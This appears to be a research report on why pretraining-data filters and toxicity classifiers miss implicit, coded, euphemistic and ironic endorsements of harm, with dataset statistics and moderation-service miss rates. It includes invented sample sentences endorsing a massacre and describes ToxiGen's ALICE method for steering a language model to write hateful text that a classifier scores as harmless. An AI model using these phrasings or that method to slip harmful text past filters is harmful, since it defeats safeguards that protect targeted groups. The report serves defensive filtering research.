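# Implicit, coded and euphemistic endorsement of harm in language model training data

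## How web text is screened for harm before training

A language model is a program that learns to continue text, starting with a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies public web pages and releases them in dated collections called crawl snapshots. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, too many for any team to read, so developers run the pages through a series of automatic filters. Most of the filters remove spam, menus and duplicates, and a few target harmful content such as pornography or abuse.

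Filters can miss pages that approve of harm in polite language, and this report is about that mistake. They can also remove pages that condemn harm by mistaking them for harmful ones.

### Depicting, discussing and endorsing harm

Suppose a city clears its homeless camps in January and four people die of cold. A news report depicts the harm: "Four people froze to death after the city cleared the camps." A medical journal discusses it: "Clearing camps in midwinter increases deaths from exposure." A columnist endorses it: "The frost did the tidying that the council never had the nerve to do."

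Endorsement presents a harm as good, deserved, justified or admirable. The columnist's sentence is an implicit endorsement because the reader has to infer the approval. It also has the mildest vocabulary of the three, mentioning only frost and tidying, while the news report and the journal both mention death.

That causes a problem for a lexical scorer, meaning any harm filter whose output depends mainly on which words appear. Some lexical scorers are plain word lists, and others are trained classifiers that rely on particular words. Either kind is liable to rate the journal as more harmful than the column. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), an analysis of harmful content in web corpora, criticizes keyword filters for confusing educational material, such as medical discussion of self-harm, with harmful intent.

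### The address blocklist

Suppose the columnist publishes on a personal blog, and a crawler copies the whole 900-word column. The order of the filters varies between pipelines, but a check on the page's address usually comes early because it takes little computation. The pipeline drops any page that matches a blocklist, which is a fixed list of words or web addresses. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, combined a list of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address, weighted by severity, to target fraudulent sites and sites devoted to pornography, violence or gambling. They also found that widely used blocklists wrongly include popular blogging platforms. Once a developer corrects that mistake, the column passes the address check, as do other blogs.

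An address filter does not read a page's text, so it cannot tell one post on a site from another. It also removes few pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that address filters removed 0.9% of 252.6 billion pages. Yet some corpora have no other filter for harmful content. The company Hugging Face filtered FineWeb, a large English corpus, for harm only by address, and the *FineWeb Datasheet* acknowledges that a significant number of the remaining documents could be considered toxic or harmful. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for phones, continues the practice with a public list of addresses in categories ranging from adult sites to fake news.

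### The word blocklist and what it removed from C4

A word blocklist checks the text itself, one word at a time. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which was used to train Google's T5 model. Its makers started with the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and dropped every page that contained any entry on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words.

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that the company used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock chose entries by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and it admits that the answer is subjective. The question is sensible for autocomplete but has little to do with whether a passage approves of hurting anyone.

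Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion. It therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed, as one would expect when a single match removes a page, since longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

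Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among pages that mentioned identities, those that mentioned sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. The researchers then read 50 removed pages and judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

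The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a model trained on tweets, so the exact rates for web pages may be inaccurate, but labelling error alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web corpora. Penedo and colleagues likewise did not apply word rules to page text, reasoning that such rules easily block medical and legal pages.

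Nearly all of this evidence concerns pages that the list wrongly removed. Dodge and colleagues observe that text can be hateful without containing bad words, for example through innuendo, but they do not count the pages that the list wrongly kept. C4's rule removes a charity's page against sex trafficking because it contains the listed word "sex", while it keeps the column about the frost, which contains no listed words.

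### Language and quality filters

The language filter removes one of the largest shares of text, but it doesn't screen for harm. Penedo and colleagues used a small classifier trained on Wikipedia to recognize 176 languages from short sequences of characters. They discarded any page whose best-matching language scored below 0.65. FineWeb's developers set the same threshold for English, and about 40% of documents met it, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on its multilingual successor. The columnist's text passes this filter because it is in plain English.

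The quality filter comes next. It is a rule or classifier that keeps pages resembling well-written reference text, whatever they argue. The rules check mechanical features of the text. C4's makers deleted lines that lacked a final punctuation mark and pages with fewer than five sentences. The developers of Olmo 3 dropped pages that were too short or too long, had too few letters and digits, or repeated themselves, and those three tests alone removed 75% of their starting pool. A well-formatted newspaper-style column meets all these requirements.

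Trained quality classifiers apply a stricter standard of the same kind. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face prompted the language model Llama 3 to give each sample page up to five points. Under the prompt, which the *FineWeb Datasheet* prints in full, pages earn points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and a clear style. None of the criteria concern what the page approves of. A smaller classifier then applied the same standard to the rest of the corpus.

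A quality classifier's judgement can be shallow. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility to AI online, ran several kinds of text through three public pipelines, including the output of Iocaine, a tool that feeds junk text to web crawlers. The quality classifier from the DCLM pipeline, another open recipe for web corpora, scored 89.7% of that junk above its threshold for keeping text. Earlier steps that take less compute did catch the junk, but they did so because it was in no recognisable language or failed mechanical rules, and neither reason applies to a fluent essay.

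Quality scores can also determine how often a page is repeated in the training data. *Olmo 3* reports discarding the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeating the highest-scoring text up to about seven times. This scheme could repeat a polished page that endorses harm several times and discard a clumsy page that condemns it.

### Toxicity classifiers and Perspective API

The last filter is the toxicity classifier, a small trained model that scores a text for rude, hateful or abusive content. Many pipelines lack one. The step-by-step count for Olmo 3 lists none, and FineWeb did not use one. Others have added a similar filter, such as the classifier for sensitive content described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which is built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

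For most of the past decade, the standard tool was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study it and found 29 that used it to filter pretraining data. Google and DeepMind were among the developers who did so.

Perspective's toxicity scores are based on human ratings. According to developer notes reproduced by ModsysML, a moderation tool, three to ten paid raters mark whether a comment is toxic, and the share who say yes becomes its label. If six out of ten say yes, the label is 0.6. A model trains on millions of these comments, many from Wikipedia and New York Times forums, to predict the labels of unrated comments. Its prediction is a score between 0 and 1, and the developer of a corpus picks a threshold and removes text that scores above it. The notes recommend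 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering training data because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. The model tends to give overly high scores to comments that merely mention groups that are often targets of abuse.

It is tempting to read a score of 0.8 as "eight readers in ten would object", and the notes encourage that reading. Hartmann and colleagues reject it. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real corpus, so the number corresponds neither to a share of readers nor to severity. They list further limits:

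- The model takes no account of who is speaking, to whom, or in reply to what.
- It scores only the first 501 characters of a text. For the column that means roughly the first 80 words, unless the developer splits the page into pieces.
- Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.
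- The service systematically misses implicit hate, which depends on background knowledge.

A better model could fix some of these faults, but the definition of toxicity would still be an obstacle. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. A strict rater might call the column unreasonable, but it is pleasant to read and doesn't insult or threaten anyone, so even a model that predicted the raters' verdicts perfectly might give it a low score.

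Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the service's last day at 31 December 2026, offers no help with migration, and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. The service's influence will outlast it. Existing corpora keep the gaps it left in them, and Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify therefore inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets of text so that later researchers have a fixed record to compare against.

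### Measuring the errors

Three figures describe how well a filter does. Take an invented set of 10,000 pages, of which 100 endorse harm.

| | Filter drops | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page endorses harm | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Page does not | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful pages that the filter catches, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of those pages that it misses, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%. Precision is the share of dropped pages that are actually harmful, here 30 out of 50, or 60%.

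Accuracy is nearly useless for judging these filters. The filter in the table classifies 99.1% of pages correctly, but a filter that kept every page would classify 99% correctly. Raising the threshold, as Perspective's notes advise, usually increases precision and lowers recall, so the filter removes fewer harmless pages but misses more harmful ones.

Precision also takes much less work to check than recall. Someone reads the 50 dropped pages and counts the mistakes, as in the audit of C4's dropped pages, which was larger. To measure recall, someone has to find the 70 harmful pages among the 9,950 that the filter kept, and in a real corpus the kept pages number hundreds of millions or more. Researchers mostly avoid this search by using test sets, collections of texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless, and counting how many of the harmful ones a scorer lets through.

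## What it is to endorse harm without saying so

People who label a test set for endorsement of harm often disagree when the author of a text only implies approval. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) paid workers to sort thousands of tweets from the accounts of American hate groups into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither. Three workers labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of them. The workers had a definition of hate speech and examples of each kind, so labellers seem to need more exact guidance.

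A blunt author states both the harm and the approval. A text endorses a harm implicitly when it meets three conditions:

1. No sentence in it, read at its ordinary meaning, endorses the harm.
2. A reasonable reader who knows the setting has to suppose that the author approves of the harm in order to understand why the author wrote those words.
3. The author could expect such a reader to work this out.

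### One endorsement in five versions

Suppose a mob sets fire to the riverside quarter of a town, where an invented people called the Vellish live, and eleven of the Vellish die. Five people in the town express approval in different ways. The last row of the table is a news report containing no approval.

| Version | Text | Cues for a lexical scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "The mob was right to burn out the Vellish, and the eleven dead deserved it." | "mob", "burn", "dead", "deserved", the group's name |
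| Euphemistic | "The riverside clearance was overdue, and the town is healthier for it." | None, and "healthier" looks benign |
| Coded | "Here's to lantern night, and may every town have one." | None, unless the scorer has learned that insiders call the fire "lantern night" |
| Ironic | "Such a tragedy by the river. However shall we manage with eleven fewer Vellish?" | The group's name, and "tragedy", which is more typical of condemnation |
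| Scholarly | "In its effect on civic cohesion, the fire compares favourably with slower methods of resettlement." | "fire", which is common in harmless text |
| News report | "A mob burned the Vellish quarter last night and killed eleven people." | "mob", "burned", "killed", the group's name |

These cues are predictions from the vocabulary, and a real classifier might weigh them differently. Still, as with the column about the frost, the implicit endorsements have milder vocabulary than the news report. Even the blunt version contains no obscenity, so a filter using a word list like the one applied to C4 would probably keep it. A toxicity classifier is more likely to catch it, partly because the blunt version names a group. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) replaced the ordinary names of groups in hateful messages with coded ones, and Perspective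 API consistently rated the coded messages as far less toxic.

### How a reader recovers the approval

The standard account of unstated meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) separates what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates. In his first example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison. The listener assumes that the remark is relevant, which it is if the speaker thinks the friend is the type to steal.

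Grice's explanation is that people expect each other to cooperate in conversation by being informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. When a speaker openly fails to do so, the listener looks for an assumption that would make the remark cooperative after all. The speaker implicates that assumption if the remark requires it and the speaker expects the listener to be able to work this out. The second and third conditions in the definition above adapt this idea.

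In the ironic version, the writer calls the fire a tragedy and then worries about how the town will manage. The worry is too exaggerated for someone in mourning, and the writer doesn't hide the exaggeration, so the aim can't be to deceive. The reader looks for a related thought that the writer might really hold, and the obvious one is the opposite, that the deaths are no loss. Grice requires that a listener be able to replace the intuition about what a speaker means with an argument like this. Labellers could adopt the same rule, under which anyone who senses approval in a text should be able to write out the steps.

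A writer can also imply something by leaving information out. Grice imagines a teacher whose reference for a student applying for a philosophy job praises only his English and his attendance. The teacher must know more and must know that the reader wants it, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Similarly, the scholarly version of the endorsement compares ways to move a population only on cohesion and speed, leaving out the deaths that a reader would expect it to count.

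That sentence also relies on presupposition, which is information that a speaker takes for granted. Such information normally belongs to the common ground, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* defines as information that the parties presume they share. Comparing the fire with "slower methods of resettlement" presupposes that the fire was itself a method of resettlement, and so that somebody reasonable might want the Vellish gone. A reader who answers "that's not true" disputes only the favourable comparison. In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes the same difficulty with unstated messages in general. The listener has to interrupt with something like "hey, wait a minute" and spell the message out, and the speaker can then reply, "You said it, not me."

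Framing is the choice of a description that makes one judgement of an event seem natural. Grice's example is a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" matching the score of a song, when "sang" would have done. Both descriptions fit the performance, but only the longer one suggests that it was dreadful. "Clearance" and "burning" both describe what happened by the river, but "clearance" makes it sound like the removal of rubble. This kind of meaning depends on the wording, so an accurate paraphrase can lose it, and a labeller who reads only a summary of a page may miss the endorsement.

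An author can also endorse harm by praising a person or a past event without mentioning the harmful act. Suppose a sixth writer says about the man who lit the first torch, "He never asked for thanks. He just loved this town." The writer recommends nothing, but implicitly praises him for lighting the torch, since that is the only thing the town could thank him for. ElSherief and colleagues allow for this in their category of incitement, which includes posts that glorify a hate group or its ideology without urging anyone to act. Camp describes a real case in which animal rights activists ran a website that listed "Top Twenty Terror Tactics" along with details of employees at an animal-testing company. On the site, the activists praised an "upswing in action" against the company and told readers to keep up the good work. In 2009 an American court held them liable for making threats.

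### Implicit, coded, euphemistic and obfuscated text

ElSherief and colleagues define implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language, including sarcasm, metaphor and roundabout phrasing, that disparages a protected group. This broad category is convenient for collecting examples, but it combines texts that get past filters for different reasons.

In implicit text, the reader has to infer the claim. The scholarly sentence uses no secret vocabulary, and any attentive reader who knows about the fire can work out what its author thinks.

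Coded text hides its claim from outsiders. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites. An expression with two such meanings is a dog whistle. Once a reader learns what "lantern night" refers to, the toast is almost as blunt as the first version. A good glossary would therefore expose the toast, but it would not expose the scholarly sentence.

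Euphemistic text softens the claim without concealing it. Everyone in the town knows what "the clearance" was. Grice gives a mild example, in which someone describes a man who has broken up all the furniture as "a little intoxicated". In the euphemistic endorsement, the approval is open, since "overdue" can hardly be neutral, but the reader has to fill in the harm.

Obfuscated text disguises only the spelling, as in "The m0b was right to bvrn out the Vell1sh." A person can read this easily, and a program that restores the letters recovers the blunt version with all its cues.

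Writers can combine these methods. The post "l@ntern night was overdue" is both coded and obfuscated, so a reader who corrects the spelling still has to know what "lantern night" refers to.

### Insinuation and plausible deniability

Writers have several reasons to be indirect, including politeness and wit, but with harmful messages a common one is to avoid blame. In insinuation, as Camp describes it, a speaker uses a sentence with a harmless literal meaning to convey a different, risky message. If anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have been "just saying" the harmless part. Her oldest example is Henry II of England, who is supposed to have asked in 1170 whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest. His knights killed the Archbishop of Canterbury, and Henry denied that he had meant to incite murder. A speaker who uses sarcasm or a joke can disown the literal meaning as well,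 by claiming to have been "just kidding".

Such denials are possible because the listener infers the hidden message from assumptions that are specific to the situation and hard to prove. On Camp's account, a speaker has plausible deniability as long as some other reading is reasonable. That reading must fit the words and the conversation so far, and it must make the remark at least minimally cooperative. The scholarly writer can offer such a reading by saying that he was comparing administrative outcomes and took the horror of the deaths as given. The ironic writer is in a weaker position, because no sincere mourner would ask how the town will manage.

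A denial can protect a speaker even when nobody believes it. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, argues that listeners can be justifiably confident of what a speaker intended without knowing it, just as someone with a lottery ticket can be confident of losing without knowing it. Sam Berstler, in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, thinks that listeners sometimes do know, but social norms prevent them from acting on it. In one of Berstler's examples, a professor at a faculty meeting glares at her rival and remarks that nobody would ever dream of breaking confidentiality. Everyone understands the accusation, but the group keeps hostile messages on an unofficial track and courteous ones on an official track, so the rival would breach good manners by answering the insult openly.

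These accounts explain why authors use indirect endorsement, but they give a labeller little reason to overlook it. A labeller sorting web pages doesn't have to follow office manners or prove anything against the author. Camp calls the standard for holding a speaker responsible "a high epistemic bar", and it should be high when the result is a prison sentence. Leaving a page out of a training corpus doesn't punish anybody, so a developer can reasonably act on a confident reading that falls short of knowledge.

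### Three tests

**Can the author cancel the inference without contradiction?** If we add "but I don't approve of the fire" to each version, the blunt one contradicts itself, because its author has just said that the mob was right. The scholarly one becomes odd but stays consistent, so the test separates explicit endorsement from implicit. Walczak's *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation* explains why. In Grice's framework, a speaker can cancel only what is conversationally implicated, and trying to cancel what is said produces a contradiction. Philosophers have also used the test to tell implicature from presupposition, as Blome-Tillmann notes in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*. The scholarly writer can disclaim approval, but he can't easily add that the fire was not a method of resettlement, because his comparison depends on its being one.

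Passing the test shows only that an implicature may be present, as RISC's *The Cancellability Test for Conversational Implicatures* (2016), the summary of a talk, points out. The news report also passes, though it implies no approval. According to *Infelicitous Cancellation*, a cancellation can succeed even when the result sounds wrong, so oddness does not count as failing the test.

The philosopher Matthew Weiner argued that speakers can't always cancel an implicature. *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable* replies that the speakers in his examples don't intend to cancel anything. Endorsements of harm often come with disclaimers that are likewise not meant to cancel the implicature. The animal rights website told readers not to get "any funny ideas" and, in the same passage, supported people who work outside the law. A labeller should therefore ask whether a sincere disclaimer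 would cancel the inference, and should not treat an insincere one as proof that the text doesn't endorse harm.

**Would a sympathetic reader take it as approval?** Someone who was glad about the fire would recognise the toast to lantern night as approval, while an outsider would pass over it, so this test is the most useful one for coded text. Its weakness is that sympathizers enjoy neutral reports too. The labeller has to ask whether such a reader would think the author is on their side or would only be pleased by the news.

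**Does the text lose its point without the approval?** The reader assumes that the author does not approve and looks for another reason to have written the words. The ironic version has no other reason, while the news report keeps its whole purpose. This is the most important of the three tests because it follows Grice's requirement that the listener must need the supposition, in this case that the author approves, to make sense of the remark. The answer is less certain for the scholarly version, which could still inform somebody about cohesion, although it is hard to see why a neutral scholar would rank a massacre among methods of resettlement.

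### Hard cases

The sentence "Burglaries in the town fell by 40% in the year after the fire" may or may not imply approval of the fire, depending on where it appears. In either case, the author could add that they don't approve without contradicting themselves, and a sympathizer might well cheer. In an annual table of crime figures, the sentence makes sense without any approval. As a reply to someone who has just called the fire an atrocity, it is relevant only if the author thinks the drop in burglaries counts in the fire's favour. A pipeline that cuts pages into short pieces can separate the reply from the remark it answers, and then neither a person nor a program could tell whether the sentence implied approval.

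Even with the context, the sentence may be ambiguous. Grice accepts that an implicature can be indeterminate when several suppositions would each make sense of a remark. Here the author might mean that the fire was justified, that the Vellish were thieves, or that the town hired more police afterwards. Under Camp's rule, a speaker is responsible for an objectionable message if every reasonable reading leads to it. The reading about the police does not, so the right label is "uncertain" unless the context rules that reading out.

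Someone might sincerely argue that "the council should end the riverside rent subsidy, although some Vellish families will lose their homes." The author approves of the policy and treats the lost homes as a downside. The argument doesn't depend on approving of the harm, since the author would presumably be pleased if someone found a way to save the money and keep the families housed. Almost every serious policy hurts somebody, so a labeller who treated every accepted harm as an endorsement would mark most political writing as harmful.

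A policy argument can still endorse harm, however. ElSherief and colleagues classify a call to end all non-white immigration as a threatening kind of implicit hate. The proposal harms people because of their race, and its author offers no other benefit that might explain it. If the council's critic rejected the cheaper scheme that kept everyone housed, the evictions would start to look like the purpose. An author who writes that the families deserve to lose their homes has endorsed the harm explicitly.

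The last case is quoted approval with no rebuttal. A reporter writes, "'They had it coming,' said a baker who watched from the bridge." The baker endorses the killings. The reporter probably does not, because reporters can use such a quotation to inform readers about the town without agreeing with it, and they often leave quotations without comment. Silence is stronger evidence of agreement where readers would expect a comment, as they expect praise in Grice's reference letter. A personal blog that lists a dozen such quotations under the title "The town speaks", and quotes no Vellish people, is hard to explain unless the blogger agrees. Labellers should record separately whether the page contains an endorsement and whether its author shares it.

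### Whether the endorsement is only in the reader

Someone could object that the endorsement comes from the reader, and that labellers project their own suspicions onto innocent text. The words of the statistic are the same in the crime table and in the argument, and two people with different backgrounds can read the same reply differently. People accused of insinuation often make this argument themselves. Camp recalls that when critics objected to Donald Trump's remark about blood coming out of a debate moderator's "wherever", he replied that only "a deviant" would think he meant anything improper.

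One reply appeals to the speaker's intention. For Grice, what a speaker implicates depends on what the speaker thinks and expects the listener to work out, so a reader who invents a message is mistaken. But intentions are private. Camp reports the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's view that one can pin a statement on a speaker but never an insinuation, because the speaker "can always wriggle out of it". Intentions are even harder to establish on the web, where the author may be anonymous and is seldom around to answer questions.

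For some texts, the conventional meaning of the words is a firmer basis for identifying endorsement. If a person says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", the word "therefore" commits him to a link between being English and being brave, whatever he privately thinks. Calling something "overdue" conveys approval in much the same way. An established code is also a convention, though only among insiders. But convention can't explain how fresh irony or a well-placed statistic conveys endorsement. These rely on conversational implicatures, which Grice holds are not, at least at first, part of the meaning of the words that give rise to them.

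The most useful reply for labellers is Camp's argument that responsibility depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words in context. Otherwise, she wrote in *Sounds of Silence* (2017), a post on the Blog of the APA, even the least plausible reinterpretation would shift all responsibility from the speaker to the audience.

American courts already apply such a standard to threats. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had said that, if the army made him carry a rifle, he wanted President Johnson in his sights first. The justices noted that the remark was conditional, that he made it at a political rally, and that the crowd laughed. In a later case, a court held anti-abortion activists liable for posters that listed doctors' names and addresses, with the names of the wounded in grey and those of the dead crossed out. No sentence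 on the posters threatened anyone, but several abortion providers had recently been murdered, and such posters had become known as death threats. In both cases the judges relied on public facts about the setting, not on the speaker's word or one listener's reaction alone.

This reply answers the objection, but someone has to decide who the reasonable reader is. Camp describes a proposal by two legal scholars to judge threats against abortion providers as a reasonable provider would, since others may not know the history that makes a poster frightening. She also concedes that the standard becomes unstable when political groups share few assumptions. The toast to lantern night would look harmless to most paid labellers, so a test set that includes it needs at least one labeller who knows what happened by the river.

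## Datasets of implicit hate and what scorers miss on them

Most measurements of what scorers miss come from test sets of implicit hate, which overlaps with implicit endorsement of harm but isn't the same thing. Most definitions of hate speech require an attack on people for their race, religion, sex or similar traits. They would cover a tweet that calls some nationality lazy, although it endorses no harm, but not the columnist who welcomed the deaths in the homeless camps. Still, both kinds of text can lack the words that lexical scorers rely on, so a scorer that fails on implicit hate will probably fail on implicit endorsement too.

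Researchers who test scorers in English mostly use three collections: Latent Hatred, ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames.

### Latent Hatred

ElSherief and colleagues built Latent Hatred because most earlier datasets were full of swearing. Researchers had usually found hateful posts by searching for hateful words. In two large Twitter datasets, roughly 70% or more of the hateful posts contain expletives, compared with 3.2% in Latent Hatred.

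The team started with the Southern Poverty Law Center's 2019 report on American hate groups and took the three most-followed Twitter accounts from each of eight ideological clusters, such as neo-Nazi and anti-Muslim groups. From 2015 to 2017 those accounts posted 4,748,226 tweets, retweets and replies. The researchers kept tweets that contained one of the 25 words most typical of each ideology. They then ran HateSonar, which classifies text as hateful, offensive or neutral, and discarded the tweets it labelled offensive but not those it labelled hateful. Finally, they discarded any remaining tweet that contained a word from NoSwear or Hatebase, two lists of swear words and hate terms.

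Paid workers then sorted about 19,000 of the remaining tweets, with three workers assigned to each. By majority vote, they labeled 933 as explicit hate, 4,909 as implicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful. At least two of the three workers agreed on 95.3% of tweets, but at least two would agree 78% of the time if all three chose among the three labels at random.

Sorting the implicit tweets into finer categories was too hard for the paid workers, who agreed less than 30% of the time, so the team trained three research assistants to do it. On a shared batch of 150 tweets, the assistants reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second check halfway through gave 0.55. The assistants also rejected about 15% of the tweets the crowd had labelled implicit hate because they considered them not hateful, which left 4,153.

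| Category | What the tweets do | First round | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Present the majority as the real victims of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 |
| Incitement | Flaunt the in-group's power, or glorify hate groups and their ideas | 1,176 | 1,269 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Link a group with crime or terrorism, or deny events such as the Holocaust | 1,032 | 1,133 |
| Inferiority | Imply that a group is worth less than others | 241 | 863 |
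| Irony | Demean a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 134 | 797 |
| Threats | Suggest that a group should lose rights, opportunities or safety | 57 | 666 |
| Other | | 58 | 80 |
| Total | | 4,153 | 6,346 |

Incitement and threats come closest to endorsement of harm and together make up about 30% of the final set. The toast to lantern night would probably count as incitement.

The final set is larger because inferiority, irony and threats were too rare to train a classifier on. To find more examples, the team trained the small language model BERT on the first 4,153 tweets, ran it on 364,300 unlabelled ones and sampled from those it assigned to the three rare categories. They also added posts from two other datasets, and the assistants labelled all the additions. Irony rose from 3% of the set to 13%, so its share of the final set doesn't reflect how often hate groups use it.

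Of the BERT versions trained on the dataset, the one that caught the most implicit hate still missed 27% of it. It missed 36% of the incitement and 30% of the grievance, but only 9% of the irony and 5.5% of the threats. A classifier had helped to find examples for the irony and threat categories, and ElSherief and colleagues warn that examples found this way may be easier than others, so the low miss rate for irony doesn't show that irony is easy to detect.

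They also read 100 of the hateful tweets that this model missed. A quarter depended on how the writer framed a person or group, and 19% on an implied link between statements, as in "I like him and he's white". Idioms accounted for 17% and irony for 15%. Another 15% used coded symbols, so a glossary of codes would have helped with only a small share of the misses.

### ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames

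Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write the examples. For each of 13 minority groups, they gathered hateful sentences from forums and Reddit and harmless ones from blogs and news articles. They gave small batches of these to GPT-3, which continued with similar sentences. They added the best outputs to their pool of examples and repeated the process. The resulting dataset has 274,186 short statements, half meant to be toxic and half meant to be harmless. Of all the statements, 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs.

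For 14,174 of the statements, a toxicity classifier also influenced the choice of words. The method, ALICE, builds a sentence one word at a time and keeps the ten most promising versions as it goes. When the aim is a hateful sentence that looks harmless, it ranks each possible next word by this score:

score = 0.5 × log P(word, given the sentence so far) + 0.5 × log P(harmless, given the sentence with that word added)

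GPT-3 supplies the first probability and the classifier supplies the second. Suppose the classifier gives the sentence a 90% chance of being harmless with one word and a 30% chance with another. Because the two terms have equal weight, ALICE prefers the first word unless GPT-3 gives the second more than three times the probability of the first. The researchers also ran the method in reverse to make harmless sentences that look toxic.

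Steering a model to fool a classifier may make its sentences harmless instead of disguising the harm. In a comparison of 250 statements, people agreed that the output was toxic for 67.7% of the toxic prompts when GPT-3 wrote normally, but for only 40.3% when ALICE steered it. The average toxicity rating fell from 3.75 to 2.97 out of 5. ALICE fooled the classifier with 26.4% of its sentences, compared with 16.8% for normal GPT-3 output, but partly because its sentences were milder.

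ToxiGen's main release labels each statement by the kind of prompt that produced it, so many statements labelled toxic are not toxic. The paper's 94.5% figure is the share judged to be hate speech among statements that annotators had already judged toxic, so it does not measure the accuracy of the prompt-based labels. People labelled a smaller set of statements, but all three annotators agreed in only 55% of cases.

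Social Bias Frames, which Maarten Sap and colleagues published in 2020, collects 44,671 posts from social media and other datasets. Annotators recorded how offensive each post was, which group it targeted and what it implied about that group. The dataset keeps profanity, which appears in 28.5% of the hateful posts. ElSherief and colleagues found that 31% of the posts are questions that lead up to a mean joke. More than 93% of the posts mentioning Jewish people are toxic, according to Hartvigsen and colleagues, so a classifier trained on such posts could do well by flagging the word "Jewish".

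### What a miss rate on these sets means

Latent Hatred and ToxiGen consist of text selected or generated to lack the words filters look for. A filter using only the NoSwear list would catch almost nothing in Latent Hatred, because the researchers had already used that list to remove matching text. A high miss rate on these sets therefore shows that a scorer relies on those words, but it can't tell us what share of hateful text the scorer would miss on the open web, where plenty of it contains slurs.

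The proportion of implicit hate varies widely between datasets. In the first round of Latent Hatred, 84% of the hateful tweets were implicit, while in *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian text, the figure is 7%. Language and labelling rules may explain some of the gap, but Latent Hatred's search for tweets without hateful words must account for much of it.

The texts in these datasets are also much shorter than the columnist's 900-word piece. ToxiGen's statements average 90 characters, and Latent Hatred consists of tweets. A longer text gives a scorer more evidence of the author's views, but it also surrounds the revealing sentence with harmless ones.

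To estimate how much scorers miss in ordinary use, researchers have to label a representative sample, most of which will be harmless. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) does this in several languages. It tests Perspective, the five most-downloaded open classifiers for each language, and the language model GPT-5.1. For the tools that give scores, it reports average precision, a ranking measure suited to data where hateful items are rare.

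### Five moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) report the broadest test of commercial scorers. In 2024 they sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. From ToxiGen they used only human-labelled statements on which all annotators agreed. They compared the results with those on Civil Comments, where the comments are longer, averaging 48 words, and the hate is mostly explicit.

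| Service | Hateful ToxiGen items missed | Harmless ToxiGen items flagged | Hateful Civil Comments missed | Harmless Civil Comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% (doubtful) | 5.6% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

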